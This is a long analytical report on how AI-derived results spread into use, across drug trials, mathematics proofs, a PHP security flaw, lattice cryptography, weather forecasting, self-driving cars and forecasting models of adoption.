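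A newer analysis addresses part of this problem by comparing small companies with others of similar size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of their AI-enabled drugs passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for other drugs from similar companies. Phase 2 rates were about the same for both groups, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. The sample is again small, and success rates for the industry as a whole haven't changed.

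Several of the first AI-found drugs have failed or been dropped by their developers. Recursion dropped its leading candidate in 2025 after early signs of a benefit didn't last. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme because a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type didn't work well. The problem was with the target, not with Exscientia's molecule.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that IntuitionLabs includes among AI-associated drugs, could reach patients years before rentosertib. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, while Sotyktu did so for 14 percent. An approval would be good evidence that computers can help find a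 better molecule for a known target, but little evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

Trial results also lag far behind the technology. Insilico chose rentosertib's target three years before ChatGPT came out, and most other AI-found drugs with Phase 2 results are about as old. Today's models may be better at choosing targets, but a drug that enters Phase 1 in December 2026 and takes the usual ten years won't be approved until late 2036.

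### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining a shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind and a European research institute put the first predictions in a free database in July 2021, and a year later it covered more than 200 million proteins. By late 2025, DeepMind counted over 3 million users in more than 190 countries.

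Biologists could adopt AI-predicted protein structures quickly because they already knew how to use protein structures in their work. Looking up a prediction takes minutes, is free and requires no approval. Each prediction also comes with a confidence score, so researchers can see which parts to check by experiment.

Medicines have followed far more slowly. *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (2023), by a team that included Insilico researchers, describes using a predicted structure to find a molecule that bound to a liver cancer target. The team found it in 30 days after synthesising seven compounds. But the molecule bound only weakly, and even a strong binder needs years of improvement and testing before it can become a drug.

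AlphaFold's predictions also add little for many popular targets. Ren and colleagues, for example, designed rentosertib using structures of its target, TNIK, that other scientists had already determined by experiment. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists block it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking it will help a patient.

It is too early to tell whether AlphaFold will lead to many medicines. A project that started with the 2021 database, took three to six years to reach trials and spent ten years in them would finish between 2034 and 2037. Investors are funding such projects. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $600 million in 2025.

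### After approval

An approved drug may still reach few patients. In the United States, pharmacies fill just over a third of prescriptions for a drug in its first year on sale, and insurance coverage stays limited for several years, according to the IQVIA Institute. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* studied 190 drugs approved from 2004 to 2011 and found that about half did not reach even modest sales within a decade. When Sotyktu launched in 2022, its maker expected it to sell more than $1 billion a year, but sales in 2025 were $291 million.

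The common claim that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice comes mainly from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* by Balas and Boren (2000). They added up average delays from separate studies, including the time for a result to be published, to appear in reviews and textbooks, and to be adopted by doctors. They estimated the last delay, about nine years, from the yearly growth in the use of several established procedures, such as flu vaccination and mammography.

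The 17-year estimate of how long research takes to reach patients is a poor prediction for any particular treatment. It adds together results from different fields, and its data come from a time when doctors relied on printed journals. The delay also depends on the chosen endpoint, since a treatment that half of suitable patients receive after 17 years may have reached the first tenth of them much earlier. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on these delays in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. Three of the papers reported 17 years, but each measured a different part of the process. Adding 17 years to the trial times would be a mistake, because some of the estimates already include them.

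AI could shorten some of these delays. A doctor can now ask a chatbot about a trial published yesterday instead of waiting for a textbook to cover it, though insurers still decide whether to pay for the drug.

### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argued that a small number of broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for most of the progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He also expected clinical trials to speed up, since many take so long only because the drugs barely work.

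Trial statistics support this last point. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect. If a trial needs 320 patients to detect an effect, it needs only 80 to detect one twice as large. At the rate Insilico plans to recruit, finding 80 patients would take six and a half months, compared with 26 months for 320. Each patient would still need a year of treatment, and regulators might want a larger trial to look for rare side effects.

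Covid-19 vaccines showed how fast testing can go. The first received emergency authorisation in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Developers ran trial phases in parallel, governments paid for doses in advance, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results within months. A drug meant to slow ageing or prevent dementia would take much longer to test, however good it was.

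Amodei could be right about the rate of discovery even if most of drug development doesn't get faster. His prediction is about how much progress the world makes in a decade, while the formula for partial speed-ups limits how quickly each drug can be developed. If 7 of every 10 years stay the same, development can never become more than 1.43 times as fast. But suppose AI starts producing ten times as many good candidates in 2027, and each takes ten years to test. Approvals would then rise tenfold in 2037, if there were enough patients and trial sites, so patients would wait ten years to benefit from the faster discovery.

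Santoro's main objection is that better AI may not be enough to understand disease, because the necessary data don't exist. He thinks it's an open question whether better data and methods will solve this. Another reason for doubt is that far better tools, including fast gene sequencing, haven't stopped drug research from becoming less productive. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Amodei could answer that those tools only helped with particular steps, whereas he expects AI to do the whole job of a biologist.

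In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, institutions also limit the pace. Epoch AI expects research that needs physical experiments to lag behind work that AI can do entirely on a computer. Drug development fits that expectation so far, since AI has shortened molecule design much more than trials. If an AI understood disease much better than today's researchers, the improvement would first appear in Phase 2, where more than 40 percent of its drugs should succeed. Neither Jayatunga and colleagues nor Roland found such an improvement, but the drugs they counted came from much older AI.

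## How AI results spread in mathematics, software, cryptography, weather forecasting and driving

Mathematicians can use a new theorem as soon as they trust its proof, while a new drug needs years of trials before doctors can prescribe it. In other fields, people may have to understand a result, install it on millions of machines, buy equipment or get permission before it has much effect.

### Mathematics

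The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, formulas made only of additions and multiplications. One such map is

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

Another polynomial map undoes this one by taking each output (u, v) back to its input, (u − v², v). A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its formulas, measures how much the map stretches space around each point. For this map, it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

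On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which he had found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as a casual post on X. To check the counterexample, someone only has to calculate the map's Jacobian determinant and find two different inputs that give the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code that verifies the example.

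Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map on the day of the announcement using Isabelle, a program that tests every step of a proof (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Others posted checks in Lean, a similar program, the same day. A day later, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

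Explaining the counterexample is taking longer. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but they still can't explain the coefficients. Within a day, mathematicians could stop trying to prove the conjecture for three or more variables. They may need to know why this example works to learn whether the conjecture also fails for two.

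The news also took time to reach AI models. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). A model can learn of a new result only if it looks the result up or its developer trains a new version.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture needed a full proof, which is usually harder to check than a single example. It concerns yes-or-no questions about long strings of random bits. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to show that a quantum computer can't answer such questions by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer. They reduced the problem to one about polynomials:

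1. If a quantum algorithm reads the input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits.
2. The conjecture says that such a polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit with a substantial influence on its value.
3. An ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat.
4. Once the polynomial is nearly constant, the computer knows the answer for most inputs.

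The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on 6 November 2026. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) explains that the company's research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model, and that the company had formalised all of it in Lean. For a polynomial of degree d, the proof guarantees that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Doubling the degree therefore cuts this guaranteed minimum to about a sixty-fourth of its previous value, a small enough drop for the method above to work.

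In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote two days later that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an explanation for other specialists. The company had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before the announcement, so the experts may have had that long to study it.

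A correct proof can still mislead people who haven't understood it. Aaronson explains that the result rules out one kind of quantum speed-up that he and Ambainis already thought didn't exist. It has no effect on the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Yet one computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the result had ended the dream of quantum supremacy.

The gap between checking and understanding may be much wider for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a generalised version of it that month. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take 24 years. Other mathematicians can rely on the theorem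 without reading the proof, as long as someone has confirmed that the statement Lean checked is the right one. To get new ideas from it, they will need a much shorter explanation. AI may be able to write one, but people would still have to study it. AI is now solving so many problems that Aaronson wonders whether they will ever have time.

### Software

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, and Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, give most of the dates:

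| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers find the bugs but see no way to exploit them, so nobody fixes them |
| Earlier in 2026 | The security company Calif builds working attacks with help from AI and tells the maintainers |
| The months before the fix | The maintainers secretly get fixes to the largest web hosts |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
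| 21 October | The maintainers publish the fix |

Ferreira (2026) also reports, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that the maintainers had known of the problem since 2024. The bugs became urgent only when someone showed that attackers could use them. The maintainers then needed months to prepare a fix and get it to the hosts.

Installation was fast where one company managed many websites. DreamHost, a large web host, had updated its whole network by 22 October. But many servers have separate owners, and Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. Sites running those versions have to move to a newer one, which can break an old website. This could affect many sites, since Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running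 EOL PHP?* found outdated PHP on more than 70 percent of the publicly reachable sites it studied that run WordPress, a popular program for building websites.

WordPress can update many sites automatically. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in it in July 2026, its security team forced an update, which Wordfence thought had probably protected most sites (*WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data*, 2026). But about one in five affected sites were still unpatched five weeks later, according to a rough estimate in Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026).

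Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws before many sites had the fix, but achieved less than security experts had feared. The first attempts came four days before the fix, and mass activity began shortly after it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Japanese banks had taken services offline anyway, so the flaws disrupted people who were never attacked.

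By 26 October, attacks had worked on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to break into, but there was no sign of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two days later, The Hacker News reported that the security company Dream had found evidence that a suspected China-linked attacker, apparently using AI tools, had taken over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government (*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026)). The affected devices were firewalls, whose owners may not know that the devices contain PHP.

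Whittaker credits the secret distribution of fixes with preventing many break-ins, but also thinks website owners were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Unpatched servers may become easier to break into, since SC Media UK describes a more reliable attack that the security company Trail of Bits has built and kept private. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw, so installing the October fix may not have been enough.

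### Cryptography

Much of today's encryption would fail against a large quantum computer. Two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, should withstand one. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is much faster than exponential time for large problems. A typical quasi-polynomial formula is n^(log₂ n). For n = 1,024 it gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while the exponential formula 2ⁿ gives 2¹⁰²⁴.

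The proof checker Lean had checked the proofs by the time Anthropic published them. But it can't establish whether the algorithm threatens the encryption that a bank uses, which the bank needs to know. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to switch to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

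Assessing the results therefore took three days, but replacing encryption takes much longer. NIST asked cryptographers for quantum-resistant methods in 2016, chose the first in 2022 and published the standards in August 2024. Its draft plan gives organisations until 2035 to stop using the most common vulnerable methods. If someone broke ML-KEM, many organisations would have to replace their encryption a second time. To make such a change faster, NIST chose a backup in 2025, HQC, which is based on different mathematics.

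Some of the switch has been quick, because a few companies control the main browsers and much of the web's infrastructure and can update them automatically. By October 2025, just over a year after NIST published the standards, more than half of the web traffic from people to Cloudflare's network used quantum-resistant key agreement. But bank cards, satellites and factory controllers can stay in service for more than ten years, and some can't receive a new encryption method at all.

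An older transition shows how long the last users can take to switch. In 2005 cryptographers published an attack on SHA-1, a widely used method for detecting changes to a file. Researchers carried out a full attack of this kind in 2017. NIST wants organisations to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning.

Organisations can't safely wait for a working quantum computer before replacing their encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed adding the time needed to replace the encryption to the time the data must stay secret. If replacement takes nine years and the data must stay secret for ten, the organisation is safe only if no working quantum computer exists for another 19 years.

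### Weather forecasting

Weather centres traditionally forecast by dividing the atmosphere into millions of boxes and using physics to calculate how the air in each will change. AI models learn from records of past weather instead. Researchers at NVIDIA released an early global model, FourCastNet, in February 2022. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed that November and December.

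*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of data and tested on later weather. GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, but the trained model could produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

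ECMWF began publishing experimental forecasts from other organizations' AI models in 2023, and that October it introduced the first version of its own model, AIFS. It moved AIFS into regular operation on 25 February 2025, three years after FourCastNet appeared. On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which runs many slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is.

*ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (2025) reports that AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent. AIFS also used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But its grid was coarser, with points about 28 kilometres apart instead of 9, so it could miss local detail. ECMWF still needed its physics-based system, because AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that the older system helps to produce.

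Weather forecasters could test AI quickly because they had decades of records and could check new forecasts against the actual weather every day. Errors in an experimental forecast do no harm while forecasters still use the existing system. ECMWF already had computers, users and a way to deliver forecasts, so it could run both systems side by side. It also needed no outside regulator's approval. ECMWF spent most of the three years developing its own model, making it reliable and testing it through different seasons.

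### Driving

Self-driving cars have taken much longer, partly because mistakes during testing can kill people. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

Waymo reported giving about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 a year later and 250,000 in April 2025. In November 2026 it gave more than half a million a week. Growth had slowed from fivefold a year to roughly twofold in 19 months. Waymo can send new software to every car over the air, but it needs more cars to give more rides. If each car gives 20 rides a day, half a million rides a week require about 3,600 cars. Waymo also needs places to charge and repair them, and it has to prepare for each new city.

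Safety is slow to measure because serious crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven just over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, almost six years after public rides began. Crashes that cause injuries are more common, so evidence about them came sooner. Waymo's analysis of those miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

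A good average safety record can hide problems in unusual situations. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its record comes from other roads. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a closed construction area and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

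As the ban shows, a regulator can allow driverless cars on some roads and not others, and can withdraw permission after a failure that injures no one. This protects the public from faults that don't yet appear in the statistics. It can also put people at greater risk if the human drivers who replace Waymo crash more often on the same freeways, which can't be determined from the published average.

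### What the five fields have in common

| Field | Time to verify | Time to wide use | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Jacobian counterexample | Hours | Days for the news to spread | Explaining why it works |
| Mathematics: Aaronson-Ambainis proof | Up to several weeks, including experts' reading | Available to specialists at once | Understanding by other researchers |
| Software: PHP fix | About two years from finding the bugs to showing they were dangerous | About a day at one large host; incomplete elsewhere after nine days | Installation by separate owners |
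| Cryptography: new standards | Three days to assess Anthropic's results | About 11 years planned, 2024 to 2035 | Replacing old systems |
| Weather: AI forecasts | Months on past data, then 16 months of live trials | Three years to daily use at one centre | Development and live trials |
| Driving: Waymo | About six years for good evidence on injuries | Still limited to some cities after six years | Safety evidence, cars and permission |

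How long a result takes to verify is a poor guide to how long it takes to spread. Lean can check a cryptographic proof before publication, but replacing encryption takes a decade. The number of people or organizations that must separately decide to adopt a result seems to matter more. DreamHost could update its whole network, browser makers could change the encryption of millions of users, and ECMWF could decide when to start using AIFS. Adoption was slower where thousands of owners each had to act or where a company had to put new vehicles on the road.

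Five fields are too few to estimate how much each kind of delay matters. The cases are also famous, so they leave out correct results that nobody noticed and projects that failed. The endpoints differ too, since reading about a theorem is a much smaller change than replacing a country's encryption. Driving combines slow testing, expensive equipment and strict permission requirements, so it can't show which of the three would delay another technology most. A better comparison would follow many results within each field, including obscure ones, and measure how long each took to reach the same share of its possible users.

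## Forecasting the delay from release to wide use

Forecasters usually model in detail a few of the stages between a finished AI system and its wide use, and assume the others take little or no time. The best-known forecasting models concentrate on computing power and include much less about how long people and organisations take to change their work.

### Models built on computing power

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) was an early attempt to connect AI capabilities, investment and economic effects. In his model, AI improves as developers train it with more "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better AI automates more tasks. This attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which improves AI further. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three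 years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Davidson dealt with adoption mainly through a definition. In the summary on the website of Coefficient Giving (a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), AI can "readily" perform a task when organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. Many organisations have other priorities, and if they took five years, Davidson's dates could be right for what AI can do but years too early for what people use it for. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore separate how quickly AI improves from how quickly its effect on the world grows.

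Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this approach to the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment, aiming for the highest consumption over time. The planner also divides effective compute between training, which lets AI do more kinds of task, and running models, which provides more digital workers for each task. The share of tasks AI can do is

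f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

where f₀ is the share at the start, C is the effective compute behind the best model and T is the amount needed to automate everything. Δ is the number of factors of ten between the first noticeable automation and full automation. Suppose f₀ is 10 percent and C has reached a hundredth of T. If Δ is 4, AI can already do 55 percent of tasks. If Δ is 2, it can still do only 10 percent, and the other 90 percent will follow within the next hundredfold increase.

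Serving capacity is a constraint in *GATE* because training and running models compete for the same chips, and expanding the chip supply faster costs more. The model includes few barriers to adoption. Its planner uses AI for a task as soon as the benefits exceed the costs, without security reviews or contracts. Workers displaced by AI either move to other tasks at once or never work again. The model has no competing companies, so it can't represent a developer holding back a release. It also has no laws that reserve work for human judges or lawyers. With respect to adoption, its dates are therefore closer to the earliest possible than to the most likely.

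*GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner doesn't know whether AI will ever be able to do everything. This uncertainty can delay investment, much as uncertainty about revenue made Anthropic buy fewer chips than it turned out to need.

### Serving and adoption in AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading developer chooses to keep a growing share of its computing power for its own use. Dean's compute forecast for the scenario expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's to grow 3.4-fold, as its share of the total rose. But the share of the company's computing power that serves customers falls from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in late 2027. The amount serving customers still rises from 75,000 H100-equivalents to about 2 million, but it would have reached 5 million if the share had stayed at 33 percent. Dean also expected the company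 to delay releasing its best models in 2027 because they would be so useful for its own research.

The scenario doesn't need most organisations to adopt AI quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the ones that matter most are AI developers, governments and armed forces. It also argues that people can use chatbots even if their institutions haven't adopted them. A hospital has to buy a program that predicts sepsis and train its staff to use it, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

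This is a good reason not to treat the slowest hospitals as typical. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has changed much less than a hospital that reorganises its care around AI. Even if developers greatly sped up their own research, the results would still have to reach everyone else. The scenario assumes that a superintelligent AI would overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut regulations.

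### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what authors from both sides agree on. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, including learning and working on its own. Until it exists, they all expect AI to spread fairly gradually, as industries come to trust it and build the necessary software and working practices. They also agree that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. They therefore disagree mainly about whether and when strong AGI will arrive, and much less about how fast today's AI will spread.

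Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the gap between benchmarks and real usefulness is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Both groups thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A system that does well on average can still fail badly in rare cases, which rules it out for work where mistakes are unacceptable. A forecaster therefore can't use the date when AI passes a benchmark as the date when people will rely on it.

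They agreed that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. People do still do most jobs, but the second expectation has already failed, because AI systems have proved several famous conjectures in mathematics.

### A worked example

A simple model can combine serving capacity and adoption. Use is whichever is smaller, the tokens that the chips can supply (S) or the tokens that adopters want (D):

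use = min(S, D)

D = N × a × q / 86,400

N is the number of office workers, a is the share who have adopted AI and q is the number of output tokens each adopter wants per day. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives tokens per second. The numbers below are illustrative, not a forecast.

If a billion office workers each wanted a million output tokens a day, roughly the average at Meta, they would need about 12 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips could supply 6 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 for requests with 25,000 input tokens, enough for about half of the workers. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, so it could have been enough for all of the workers by the middle of 2026.

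The next table moves the example to the end of 2027. In the central case, 30 percent of the billion workers have adopted AI, each adopter wants a million tokens a day, and supply has grown 3.4-fold a year. Each other row changes one assumption. Results are in billions of output tokens per second.

| Case | Adopters want | Chips can supply | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 3.5 | 69 | 3.5 |
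| 10% of workers adopt | 1.2 | 69 | 1.2 |
| All workers adopt | 11.6 | 69 | 11.6 |
| 100,000 tokens per worker | 0.35 | 69 | 0.35 |
| 25 million tokens per worker | 87 | 69 | 69 |
| Supply grows 2.25-fold a year | 3.5 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Supply grows 4.1-fold a year | 3.5 | 101 | 3.5 |
| Requests with 128,000 input tokens | 3.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

The number of tokens per worker affects use most. Changing it moves use from 0.35 billion to 69 billion, a 200-fold range, while changing the share of adopters moves use tenfold. Doubling either would have the same effect in the central case, but tokens per worker is more uncertain, because the share can't exceed 100 percent and nobody knows how many tokens an office worker with good AI agents would want. The growth of supply affects use only when adopters want more tokens than the chips can produce. With 25 million tokens per worker, for example, use would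 be 30 billion if supply grew 2.25-fold a year and 87 billion if it grew 4.1-fold.

The same model can estimate a delay. Suppose wide use means that half of workers each use a million tokens a day, and that 10 percent had adopted AI at the end of 2025. The chips could already have served half of workers then, so the delay depends only on adoption. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the share takes ln 9 / b years to rise from 10 to 50 percent, where b is the slope. That is 2.2 years with a slope of 1, and 6.7 years with a slope of 0.33, which fits recent American adoption. If each worker wanted 100 million tokens a day, chip capacity would take 3.7 years to catch up, so chips would be the bottleneck only with the faster adoption.

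By this calculation, the world had plenty of capacity in 2026, yet companies ran short of it. One reason is that Epoch AI's supply figures are probably too high. They are also for Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5. The example pools all Blackwell chips, including those of companies that didn't need more capacity, and coding agents often send much longer inputs than it assumes. Demand also varies during the day, and if everyone worked the same eight hours, peak demand would be three times the daily average. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting a shortage.

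It also leaves out prices. In a real shortage, prices would rise and some people would stop asking for tokens. When tokens get cheaper, people find more uses for them, so q depends partly on S.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more than its use. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts included his own and those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

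| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
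| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems. Forecasts of AI's share of work tasks were much closer, though they covered a shorter period. A forecaster who correctly predicted the mathematics but assumed the economy would change as fast would have been badly wrong about employment.

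*AI 2027* underestimated revenue but overestimated the overall pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 percent. He also found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months.

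Forecasts of adoption depend heavily on whom they count. In 2025, Epoch AI used card payments by customers of the company Ramp to estimate that nearly 40 percent of American businesses paid for AI. It weighted the data to match the country's mix of industries and fitted an S-curve, which reached about 80 percent by 2028. A curve like that with a ceiling of 100 percent would pass 60 percent around the end of 2026. The Census Bureau's current figure for businesses using AI is about 25 percent.

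The two figures aren't directly comparable because Ramp's customers may adopt new technology unusually early, as Epoch AI warned. A fair test of the forecast would use newer Ramp data. But the Census figure rose only from about 18 to 25 percent in a year, which makes it unlikely that 80 percent of all American businesses will pay for AI by 2028. If the Census figure followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, it would reach 80 percent around the end of 2032. A forecast from two data points is weak, but it shows that the choice of survey can move the date by about five years.

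### Why revenue is an imperfect measure of use

Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue in autumn 2026 differed by $20 billion because of an accounting choice, not a difference in how much AI customers used. In September, press reports put the figure at $70 billion. Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts its revenue. Without the adjustment to count those sales in full, OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion.

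*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and at that pace it would have reached about $66 billion. The company had hoped for roughly $62 billion. Insiders said that customers hadn't increased their spending, and Landymore also reports that the newest model, GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut. Todd had predicted that the leading developers' combined revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, but he now thinks that may be too high.

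Use can grow while revenue stays flat if prices fall. If the price of a given capability falls 3.4-fold a year, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimated, the same spending buys about 23 percent more of it after two months. Some customers may also have moved to Anthropic or to open-weight models, which would lower OpenAI's revenue without reducing the world's use of AI.

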